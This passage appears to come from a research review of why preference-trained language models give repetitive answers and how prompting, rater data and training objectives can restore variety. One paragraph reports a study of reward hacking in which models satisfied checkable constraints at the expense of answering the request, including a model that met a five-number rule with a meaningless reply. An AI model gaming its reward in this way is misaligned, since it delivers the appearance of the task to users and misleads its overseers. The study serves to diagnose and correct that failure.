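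A simpler explanation for why lists vary is that lists of jokes on the web rarely repeat a joke, so a typical list is varied. A model trained to favor typical responses should then produce five different jokes when asked for five, even if each is a stock joke. If the model had collapsed completely, though, a hundred people who sent the same request would all get the same five.

### Poems, stories and jokes

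Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The models continued poems and stories from a given opening and wrote jokes on topics from a Reddit forum. Every method produced 30 answers to each prompt, and the list methods produced them five at a time. The scores are average embedding distances, multiplied by 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
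|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer after step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 23.2 | 39.9 |
| One answer, then another, in one conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| A plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized sampling, step by step | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| Verbalized sampling, multi-turn | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

The plain list accounts for 89% of verbalized sampling's gain on jokes, 66% on poems and 59% on stories. On jokes, asking for "another joke" does nearly as well as the list, which suggests that the model benefits mostly from having its earlier jokes in the context.

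The rest of the gain may not come from the probabilities either. Under the theory, probabilities improve on a plain list because they allow a weighted draw, but the creative-writing scores appear to count all the listed answers equally, with no such draw. Asking for probabilities may still lead a model to give less likely answers, and so may the instruction to sample at random.

In one of the paper's examples, Zhang and colleagues supplied the opening "Without a goodbye," and asked for one story at a time. They got three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses at his turntables. The plots have little in common, but the prose is ornate in all of them.

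People also noticed the added variety. Thirty raters per task scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Both answers in a pair came from the same model and the same method.

| Task and model | One answer | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, DeepSeek R1 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, Qwen3 235B | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

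For jokes, the plain list again did almost as well as verbalized sampling. For stories, raters saw no improvement from the list but did see one from verbalized sampling, which is the best evidence that the method adds something to a list. Raters judged the poems on rhythm and imagery, so that row comes closest to testing register. The poems' score of 2.39 is still nearer to "somewhat similar" than to "somewhat dissimilar." Each task used only one model and ten topics, and for eight of the topics a single person rated each pair.

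The raters judged only variety, so Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality. Across the ten models, its scores for the jokes averaged 84.0 for single answers, 83.9 for plain lists and 82.8 for verbalized sampling. Some models' scores changed much more than the average. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 84.3 to 76.4, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was judging its own jokes, rose from 77.8 to 83.9. An AI judge biased toward familiar text might also give good jokes lower scores for being unusual.

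For poems, both the plain list and the standard version of verbalized sampling lowered quality, though less in larger models. The step-by-step and multi-turn versions raised quality in the larger models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as their smaller counterparts, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models benefit more. The joke scores suggest a limit to that trend. When asked for single jokes, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 already scored 49.2 and 56.2 for variety, compared with 17.4 for Claude 4 Sonnet, so the method had less to add.

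One experiment suggests that the extra variety is useful for training. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each prompting method, another model solved them, and the researchers trained three small models on the problems and solutions. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%. Plain lists raised it to 34.3%, verbalized sampling to 36.1% and the multi-turn version of verbalized sampling to 37.5%.

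### Dice, states and donations

The correct distribution for a die roll is known. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked 600 times for a single roll, it answered 4 about half the time, and one face never came up. When it wrote 120 plain lists of five rolls instead, four faces came up exactly 120 times each, another came up 117 times and the last only 3 times. The model had evidently written five different numbers in almost every list, whereas five rolls of a real die are all different only 9% of the time.

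Verbalized sampling came much closer to even totals, with each face coming up between 70 and 120 times. The upper limit of 120 would be expected if the model still avoided repeating a number within a list. To simulate a fair die, it would therefore be better to take one number from each list and discard the others. Averaged over the models, the KL divergence from a fair die was 0.926 for single rolls, 0.058 for plain lists and 0.027 for verbalized sampling.

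The paper's main evidence that the method recovers what a model learned in pretraining comes from a test using the US states. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet give a probability for each state and averaged the probabilities over ten trials. The averages had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the relative frequencies of the state names in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text.

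The match is close, but it is with word counts, not a base model's answers. Claude may have learned which states people write about most, just as it learned their populations, and a model can report such facts without regaining any lost variety. The match is also based on the probabilities Claude stated. Zhang and colleagues counted actual answers in a larger test of 40 questions, each with at least 20 correct answers.

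| Request | KL divergence from web frequencies | Share of correct answers found | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 14.43 | 10% | 100% |
| Plain list of 20 | 4.27 | 64% | 96% |
| Verbalized sampling | 3.50 | 67% | 96% |

Most of the improvement again came from asking for a list. It had a small drawback, as about 4% of the answers were now wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling reduced neither accuracy nor safety in separate tests of commonsense reasoning and safety.

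The researchers also had models play people whom a persuader asks to donate to Save the Children, and compared the amounts with real donations in 200 conversations. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations averaged 0.390 with single replies, 0.287 with lists and 0.198 with the better version of verbalized sampling. But the average error for individual donors fell only from 0.649 to 0.625. A small Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on real conversations came even closer to the real distribution, with a gap of 0.119.

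### Independent tests and other remedies

The clearest independent comparison of verbalized sampling with another prompt is in an appendix to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a study of how to choose among models for varied answers. The study already used a prompt that asks a model for all the answers it can think of, and it left verbalized sampling out of the main experiments because it did no better. The table shows what share of the correct answers to simple questions each model gave when allowed up to 100 answers.

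| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Request for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| The same request, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| System-prompt version, without probabilities | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but the wording and placement of the request mattered more. With GPT-4o, coverage was 15 percentage points lower with the original prompt than with a plain request for every answer. A list should do well on these questions because they have short, countable answers, so the result doesn't contradict the human ratings of stories. Both models are also old, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of verbalized sampling on models released in 2026.

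Schaeffer and colleagues did test newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with simpler changes to the prompt. They collected 50 metaphors from each of 15 models on each of 12 topics, first with a plain request and then with five rewordings. In one rewording, they asked the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

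All five rewordings made each model's answers more varied on average. With the poet prompt, the embeddings of a model's answers spread across more directions, with the effective number rising from 17.4 to 28.9, even though the metaphors were about a quarter shorter. But embeddings also vary with wording, so the researchers had a language model label the idea in each metaphor for the plain request and two of the rewordings. Among the metaphors it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

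The labels may miss some of the new variety, because they cover only ideas that appear in at least ten of the sampled metaphors. The share of metaphors that fit none of these ideas rose from 20% to around 40%. Those metaphors could be original or just odd, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure their quality.

Changing how a program samples from the model has restored less variety than changing the prompt. Raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities, but a strongly favored answer remains the most likely. In the US-state example, a model that answers California 95% of the time at a temperature of 1 will still do so about 88% of the time at 1.4. Zhang and colleagues tested two models on poems at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Verbalized sampling kept a better balance of variety and quality than the other prompts, so users can combine it with a higher temperature.

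Another option is min-p sampling, which discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. It can only remove options, and is meant to keep text coherent at higher temperatures. Jiang and colleagues used it in their study of similarity between models and found that 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They took this as a sign that the fix has to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is not evidence about other methods. They cite a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors, which found that min-p was no better than standard samplers on variety or quality.

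*String Seed of Thought* (2025) gets randomness from the model's own writing. The model writes a random-looking string of characters, then uses a fixed rule to turn it into a choice. To say "heads" 30% of the time, it could convert the characters to numbers, add them up, and say "heads" if the last two digits of the total are below 30. The string need not be very random, because the uncertainty in each character adds up. If the model had just two equally likely options for each of 20 characters, it could write about a million different strings.

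This approach addresses a weakness of lists, which is that two people who ask for five jokes in separate conversations may get the same five. Different strings can lead to different jokes even when each person asks for only one. The paper reports nearly ideal results when the instructions specify the probabilities, and more varied responses on open-ended tasks. The approach works best with highly capable models and longer reasoning. For a story, the model still has to come up with the alternatives that it uses the string to choose from.

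### Is the variety still in the model?

A prompt can only bring out answers the model can still give. Zhang and colleagues argue that trained models keep much of their original variety, and their best evidence comes from poems by successive versions of Tülu 3 70B. The base model's variety score was 45.4. When asked for one poem, the model scored 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at about 30 throughout, which is about two-thirds of the base model's score.

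DPO therefore halved the variety of single poems but barely affected the variety of lists. It seems to have changed which poem comes first more than which poems the model can write. But the drop from 45 to about 30 after SFT remained even with verbalized sampling. Some of the lost poems may have been bad ones, since the comparison didn't adjust for quality.

Karouzos and colleagues, who traced most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 to SFT, disagree and hold that changes at inference time, when the model is already in use, cannot restore variety on their own. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making models vary their answers on demand, cites them for the milder claim that training data and learned weights, as well as decoding, contribute to the loss.

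The two groups measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues compared separate answers to ordinary prompts, with and without the Think models' reasoning. Skipping the reasoning is a poor test of prompting in general, because it doesn't ask the model for alternatives. Zhang and colleagues did ask for alternatives, but from a different model and only for poems. Olmo 3 may well give more varied answers too if asked for a list.

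A score of 30 also doesn't show that the base model's own poems have come back. An assistant could write five very different poems, none of them in a style the base model used. A fairer test would be to run verbalized sampling on every published stage of Olmo 3, then check how many of the base model's ideas and styles reappear among answers of similar quality.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) shows that training can damage a model's ability to follow such prompts. The researchers used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side of a cultural value, with a separate run for each side of six values, or twelve runs per model.

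As intended, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. But they also grew steadily worse at taking the other side when a prompt described it and told them to follow it. By the end, Llama 3.1 could hardly do so. The decline occurred with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and on topics absent from the training questions. It was greater with more training and with a weaker KL penalty.

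Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models were refusing to follow the prompt or could no longer identify what the other side would choose. They had the models identify which action matched a described value, and this ability declined at much the same rate as the ability to follow the prompt. Most failures to follow the prompt occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognize the matching action. The researchers then trained the final Llama models briefly on recognition alone. Both recognition and prompt-following rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. A little training therefore repaired the loss, although an explicit prompt had not.

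The recognition questions were worded like the steering prompts, which may explain some of the recovery. The training was also much more one-sided than a commercial assistant's, and it used only multiple-choice questions. When writing freely, some models could still argue for a side they no longer chose from a list, though this ability also declined with more training. Nobody has shown the same loss for jokes or stories, and the Tülu 3 results suggest that ordinary preference training leaves a model able to list alternatives. How well a prompt works still depends on how the developer trained the model, so a prompt that works on one release may fail on the next.

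### Would different developers' models become less alike?

Models that each give more varied answers don't necessarily differ more from one another. Two assistants that pick evenly from the same five jokes repeat themselves less than two that always tell the mugging joke, but they are just as interchangeable.

The metaphor experiment comes closest to testing this. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the variety within each of the 15 models separately from the differences between the models' average answers. One measure of those differences, based on the angles between the averages, fell by 3% to 12% under four of the five rewordings and rose by 4% under the other. Two other measures, which reflect how many directions the averages spread in, rose by 2% to 28%. The rewordings clearly made each model less repetitive, but their effect on how far apart the models were was weak and inconsistent.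 All 15 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the researchers treated two models from the same company like any other pair.

Verbalized sampling has had no such test, and its theory gives little reason to expect models to diverge. If it worked perfectly, each assistant would return to its base model's distribution, so the assistants would be as alike as their base models. That would remove any similarity that preference training had added, but not the frequent choices that the base models share, such as comparing time to a river.

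All of these methods also require someone to use them, and most people type an ordinary request and read the first answer, so they get the default. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a company could apply such a method for everyone by adding instructions to its system prompt or rewriting requests behind the scenes. With verbalized sampling, the model would have to generate about five answers for every one the user sees. Unless the company could tell which requests call for variety, the model would do this even for questions where variety is useless. A sentence asking for less obvious ideas would add almost no computation, but if every company added the same sentence, their models could all move to the same second choice.

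## Can preference data be collected or corrected to remove the bias?

Changing the preference data could help even people who never ask for variety, unlike a special prompt. A developer could estimate how much raters favor typical text and subtract that amount from the reward. It could also change which answers raters see, who the raters are, or what it asks them to judge. Subtraction needs no new ratings, but it is easy to get wrong because typical text is often also better.

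### Subtracting typicality from the reward

Let a be a developer's estimate of the typicality weight α. Subtracting a · log π_ref(y|x) from the reward in the equation by Zhang and colleagues leaves

merit(x,y) + (α − a) · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

and the exponent in the trained model becomes

γ = 1 + (α − a)/β

If a equals α, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If a is too low, some sharpening remains. If a is too high, γ drops below 1 and training makes those proportions more even. If a exceeds α by more than β, γ becomes negative and the answer that was least likely becomes the most common. The right target for γ also depends on the model, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models are already too varied on some tasks.

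The HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token. A developer who multiplied it by the total log-probability of a 200-token answer would subtract 200 times too much, and at β = 0.1 the exponent would be about −4.7. If the developer uses the average, the estimate's standard error of 0.07 has little effect. In the earlier example of a conventional and an unusual style, the uncorrected bias multiplied the odds of the conventional style by about 31, while a correction one standard error too strong would multiply the odds of the unusual style by only about 1.5.

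A bigger risk is that α may measure more than bias. Suppose half of the 0.57 is a reward for clarity, which the HelpSteer regression left out. The conventional answers in the same example would then have 0.17 more merit, which at β = 0.1 is enough for them to make up about 85% of the model's output. Subtracting the full 0.57 would leave each style at 50%, removing a real advantage along with the bias.

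An experiment on instruction following suggests how closely an answer's likelihood can track its quality. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models in five setups, rewarding them for meeting formal constraints that a program could check. The average score for meeting constraints rose from 27 to 45 out of 100, but an AI judge's rating of how well the answers dealt with the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The answers also became less likely given the request alone. The researchers had seen the same kind of failure in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which met a requirement for exactly five numbers by answering only "No. 0 1 2 3 4."

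Adding likelihood to the reward didn't work either, because the models learned to write predictable text such as repeated phrases. Yoon and colleagues instead gave a small bonus to answers whose average log-probability fell within a range. The starting model's answer to the constrained request set the bottom of the range, and its answer to the unconstrained request set the top. Answers above the range got no bonus. With this reward, quality stayed at 4.6 and the constraint score rose to 35.

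Likelihood in that experiment partly measured whether an answer addressed the question. That matters less when every candidate is competent, but a developer that subtracts typicality everywhere would reward irrelevant answers for being unexpected. Applying the correction only among answers that have passed a check for relevance and correctness would be safer.

### Corrections in practice

No published reward model appears to subtract an estimate of typicality from human ratings. The closest work concerns AI judges. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B scored text further above the human score when the text was more likely, both for descriptions of data and for corrected grammar. The paper's correction reduced this bias and often made the judges more accurate. But it uses human scores as the standard, so it can't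 remove a preference that people share. Wataoka and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for panels of AI judges, giving a judge's vote less weight when the text is very familiar to that judge.

Developers have much more experience correcting for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. They paired an incorrect answer of about 180 words with a correct one that was either about as long or padded to nearly 480. An older reward model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

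The researchers reduced this error by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, then removing it. They don't expect such a simple fix to remove a reward model's preference for particular language models' styles. To measure that preference, they calculated how much more likely each text was under one language model than under the others, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, and some were negative. Because the measure excludes whatever is likely under all the language models, it provides little evidence about typicality in general. The correlations do suggest that a developer may have trouble separating familiar style from content inside a reward model.

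Researchers can also change how much each preference pair counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's errors on a benchmark, then reweighted the pairs and trained again. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where style pointed toward the wrong answer, while overall accuracy held steady. Accuracy fell on one set of safety questions, which they traced to a small class of training pairs. The same weights also worked for smaller and larger models in the same family.

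*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a simpler rule that gives a rater's choice less weight when the winning answer looks like the product of a cognitive bias. The paper tested this on preference data with simulated biases. A developer could use typicality as the sign of bias, but the rule would then also give less weight to typical answers that won because they were better. If raters choose the more familiar of two equally funny jokes 60 times out of 100, giving each of those wins a weight of two-thirds makes the count even. The same weight would reduce a typical answer's deserved 80–20 win to about 73–27.

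Neither method has a published test on typicality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares its method with only two others on flattery, because the rest mainly targeted length or had no public code. To adapt any of these methods to typicality, researchers would first need a benchmark in which the less typical answer is clearly better.

### Showing raters answers that differ

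Raters can choose only among the answers they see. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and both candidate replies are secular. A religious rater's choice can't reveal that they would have liked a reply that mentioned faith. Anything the two answers have in common cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so more ratings of similar pairs wouldn't reveal that preference either.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help with getting better at public speaking, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The other three usually varied along one of two scales from research on world values.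 One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

People within each country differed widely in the values they chose. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models, whose English answers almost always favored secular values and self-expression. By the study's measure, the models' answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

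That figure probably overstates the gap. The main analysis excludes questions where people chose the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35% of the time. About 14 of each person's 20 questions concerned the two scales, so a typical American's position rests on only five or six choices. With so few choices, people's scores would vary considerably even if everyone had the same tastes. The models' scores were averaged over far more answers, so they would vary less by chance.

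The default's popularity may reflect a taste for typical answers, since random choice among four answers would give it 25% of the choices. It may also have been the best answer, and the study didn't measure how probable any of the answers were.

The evidence that candidates lack variety is stronger. When the researchers sampled four answers separately from the same model, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed security values in 30%. When they asked for all four at once, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," those figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Asking for a list of five jokes works the same way, but here the developer makes the request while collecting data, so users don't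 have to do anything.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues built three sets of preference data from the same prompts to test whether the wider choice helps a model learn. GPT-4o always picked the answer that best expressed a chosen value, so the sets differed only in their candidate answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that Llama 3.1 8B expressed the value better after SFT and DPO than before. No change would give 50%.

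| Value to learn | Separate answers from one model | Separate answers from 21 models | Four answers at once from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Security | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

One model answering four times in a single reply was more useful than 21 models answering separately, as one would expect if the models' separate answers are alike. The paper reports improvements for every method and value, but answers from the 21 models worked better when the researchers taught the smaller Llama model security values by putting examples in its prompt. The experiment measures how well a model learns a value somebody has chosen for it, not whether it gives varied answers by default.

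A wider choice of candidates gives unusual answers a chance to be chosen on merit. In the earlier example, an unusual style that raters would choose 58% of the time on merit alone could compete with typical answers despite the bias, if the preference data include it. But a wider choice won't make raters less fond of typical text. It could even help a reward model learn that fondness more precisely, because the pairs would differ more in typicality.

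The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can tell how much people agree. In the first round of each conversation, raters saw Llama's default answer beside three others that it had written together, so researchers could use the dataset to test whether raters favor the more probable answer when the alternatives really differ.

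### Expert and general readers

If familiarity appeals mainly to people who read casually, a developer could hire more demanding raters. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of 28 writers trained in creative-writing master's programs with those of 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Both groups then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own work.

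The models first worked from instructions and examples. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The table shows the results for writing quality. The agreement score is 0 if readers agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree.

| | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose AI over human, prompted models | about 26% | about 57% |
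| Chose AI over human, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement, prompted models | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement, fine-tuned model | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The paper gives the prompted results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. This squares the ordinary odds, so the preferences look stronger than they do as percentages. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report a larger gap from a study with the same design and fewer general readers. Experts in that study chose the human passage 82.7% of the time against prompted models, but chose the AI passage 62% of the time after fine-tuning.

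The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers praised passages that flowed well and were clear and easy to follow, much as research on processing fluency would predict. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The higher a passage scored on AI-detection software, the less likely experts were to choose it, and the number of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer had a detectable role.

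Expert raters probably would push a model away from stock phrases. But they agreed with one another much more than general readers did, which suggests a shared taste. All were young writers living in the United States, most from a few prestigious programs, and the human passages they preferred were written by members of the same group. Neither study measured how probable the passages were under a base model, so the experts may simply like text typical of literary fiction.

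Preference training would still amplify the raters' taste if experts replaced general readers. If the reference model wrote in the style of the prompted AI passages half the time and in the style of the human writers the other half, training at β = 0.1 would turn general readers' 57% preference into odds of about 20 to 1 for the AI style. It would turn the experts' preference into odds of about 27,000 to 1 for the human style. A developer that hired only experts could end up with an assistant that is more literary but even less varied.

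A developer could avoid relying on one group's taste by recruiting raters from several groups, but only if it keeps each group's ratings separate. If it combines them, the larger or more consistent group determines which style the data favors.

### Rating a set of answers

A rater who compares two jokes can't say that they would like a different one next time. Suppose raters choose joke A over joke B 55% of the time but would rather have a page with both jokes than a page with joke A twice. If a page's value is the sum of its jokes' scores, the second preference requires

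r(A) + r(B) > r(A) + r(A)

so B must score higher than A. The first preference requires the opposite, and no pair of scores can satisfy both. Standard preference training has the same limitation, because mixing A and B can never earn a higher average reward than always telling the better joke.

Asking raters which answer is more original would help a little, because it would give the developer a separate novelty score to weigh against helpfulness. But each rater sees an answer once and can't know how often the model gives it. Models answer "Pick a word" with "serendipity" almost half the time, yet a rater who sees that answer once may think it original. A model trained on originality ratings could therefore learn to tell everyone the same surprising joke. Raters would need to see the model's usual answers alongside the new one to judge whether it adds anything.

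Song distinguishes preference data that score answers one at a time, in pairs or in longer lists. Ranking a list doesn't solve the problem if training only uses the ranks to give each answer its own score. Raters would have to compare whole sets, such as five jokes from one model and five from another, and the reward would have to be assigned to the set as a whole. Ratings of variety alone, like those Zhang and colleagues collected, aren't enough, because a set of bad jokes can also be varied. A developer also needs to know which set people prefer.

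Comparing two sets of five 200-token answers requires raters to read 2,000 tokens, while comparing two single answers requires only 400. A single verdict on ten answers also doesn't show which ones influenced it. Raters can compare sets of jokes or names fairly quickly, but this is hardly practical for long stories.

Collecting several opinions on each pair is another way to avoid false winners. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair, enough to recognize some near-ties. If 14 of them choose one joke and 11 the other, the ordinary formula gives the first joke a reward 0.24 higher. At β = 0.1, that difference would make the first joke 11 times as likely as the second if the two were equally likely before training. But the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the developer could reasonably record a tie. Collecting more opinions won't remove a shared bias strong enough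 to show clearly in the votes, and it takes 25 ratings per pair where developers usually collect one.

### Costs and what a developer can do alone

A developer could adopt any of these measures without its competitors' agreement. Changing the candidates is the easiest, because it takes one new prompt and no extra raters. Subtracting typicality requires some extra computation to run a base model on each answer, as well as separate quality ratings to estimate α. Smaller developers can use public data for some of this work. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's voting site, argues that many biases are difficult to prevent during collection and offers its data so that others can correct for them afterward.

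New human ratings cost much more. Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Lambert cites a price of a dollar or more per comparison, at which a dataset the size of Community Alignment would cost at least $230,000. It could cost more if the raters were experts or had to read whole sets.

Training on expert ratings could also lose a developer votes on public leaderboards. General readers slightly preferred the prompted AI passages that experts disliked, so a model trained to please experts might lose to a more conventional one. Giving varied answers would help it little on Arena, where voters compare one answer from each model. Only the site's operators could change that, by asking voters to compare several answers from each model.

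## Can training objectives preserve variety?

A developer that can't remove a bias from its preference data can still change how much training amplifies it. Under the standard objective, a 60–40 split among raters can become a 98–2 split in the model's answers. Several research groups have designed objectives that exaggerate preferences less or reward variety directly. In most of their experiments, models gave more varied answers with little loss of quality, although reward models and AI judges did most of the evaluation. Most of these methods counter repetition in general rather than typicality bias specifically.

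### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty combines two quantities. One is cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes text that is unlikely under the reference model. The other is the model's own entropy, which is high when its answers are varied. The penalty is cross-entropy minus entropy, so a single weight, β, controls both. Soft preference learning, a method from Slocum and colleagues, gives entropy a separate weight, λ. Training then maximizes

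expected reward + λ × entropy − β × cross-entropy

This is the average, over the model's own answers, of

r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x) − λ log π(y|x)

Dividing by λ and combining the first two terms gives

log( π_ref(y|x)^(β/λ) · exp( r(x,y)/λ ) ) − log π(y|x)

As with the standard objective, the average is highest when the model's probabilities are proportional to the expression inside the first logarithm:

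π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/λ) · exp( r(x,y)/λ )

Setting λ equal to β gives the standard result. If β stays at 0.1 and λ rises to 0.2, a 60–40 split among raters becomes a split of about 88–12 in the model's answers instead of 98–2, assuming the reference model gives both answers equally often.

Typicality bias adds α log π_ref(y|x) to the reward, so the optimum becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^((α+β)/λ) · exp( merit(x,y)/λ )

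When λ = α + β, the exponent on the reference model is 1, and equally good answers keep their original proportions. But merit also counts for less, because the formula divides it by α + β instead of β. For a one-word answer, to which the full α of 0.57 would apply, λ would be 0.67. If a correct answer's merit were 3 points higher than a wrong one's, training would multiply its probability relative to the wrong answer by 88, compared with ten trillion under the standard objective. If the two answers started out equally likely, the model would still give the wrong one about 1% of the time.

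A developer could avoid this drawback by leaving λ at 0.1 and reducing the weight on cross-entropy by α. This is mathematically the same as subtracting typicality from the reward, so it carries the same risk of removing an advantage that typical responses deserve.

Longer answers need a much smaller correction. With matched units, the right λ for a 200-token answer is about 0.103, only 3% above β, but overshooting it has large effects. Using the right value for a 20-token joke, about 0.129, would lower the exponent for 200-token answers to 0.8. In the earlier example of two equally common styles, the unusual style would then be about 25 billion times as common as the conventional one. An exponent below 1 shifts probability toward unlikely text, which is mostly nonsense, and there is vastly more of it than likely text.

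Slocum and colleagues set λ as high as 11 times β, and the model still didn't write mostly nonsense. Their training probably stopped far short of the optimum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant on HH-RLHF and compared it with a DPO version sampled at different temperatures, measuring variety across 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the temperature in all nine combinations of three quality measures and three variety measures. It beat every other sampling method they tried in six of the nine.

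One prompt was for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model twice wrote about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of code. With λ set to twice β, the new method produced one story about a Dr. Alanna and her mother and another about a Dr. Emma Hughes and her sister, although the second also mentioned an unexplained Brenden.

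Quality eventually fell as λ rose. The drawback also appeared in mathematics, where standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, soft preference learning beat standard DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts. Variety helps when a program can pick out the correct attempt, but not when a user reads only the first.

### Matching the split among raters

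Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set a more specific target for questions with no single correct answer. They want the model's answers to divide in the same proportions as people's preferences. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80.

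Their method, preference matching, leaves out the reference model and maximizes

expected reward + entropy

This is soft preference learning with λ = 1 and β = 0, so each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r). Suppose raters prefer joke A to joke B 60–40, which gives A a reward 0.41 higher. Setting B's reward to zero gives the following totals:

| Share of joke A | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
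|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 98% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The total is highest when the model tells joke A 60% of the time, whichever joke the reference model favors. If raters chose joke A only because it was familiar, the model would still tell it 60% of the time. Preference matching therefore keeps training from amplifying a typicality bias but doesn't remove it.

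The next table compares the three objectives in two cases. In the first, the reference model gives three equally good one-word answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and raters have the full typicality bias. In the second, a correct and a wrong answer start out equally likely, and 95% of raters prefer the correct one.

| Objective | Three equally good answers | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|
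| Standard, β = 0.1 | 96.6%, 3.2%, 0.2% | nearly 100% |
| Soft preference learning, β = 0.1, λ = 0.67 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 98.9% |
| Preference matching | 42.7%, 31.9%, 25.3% | 95.3% |

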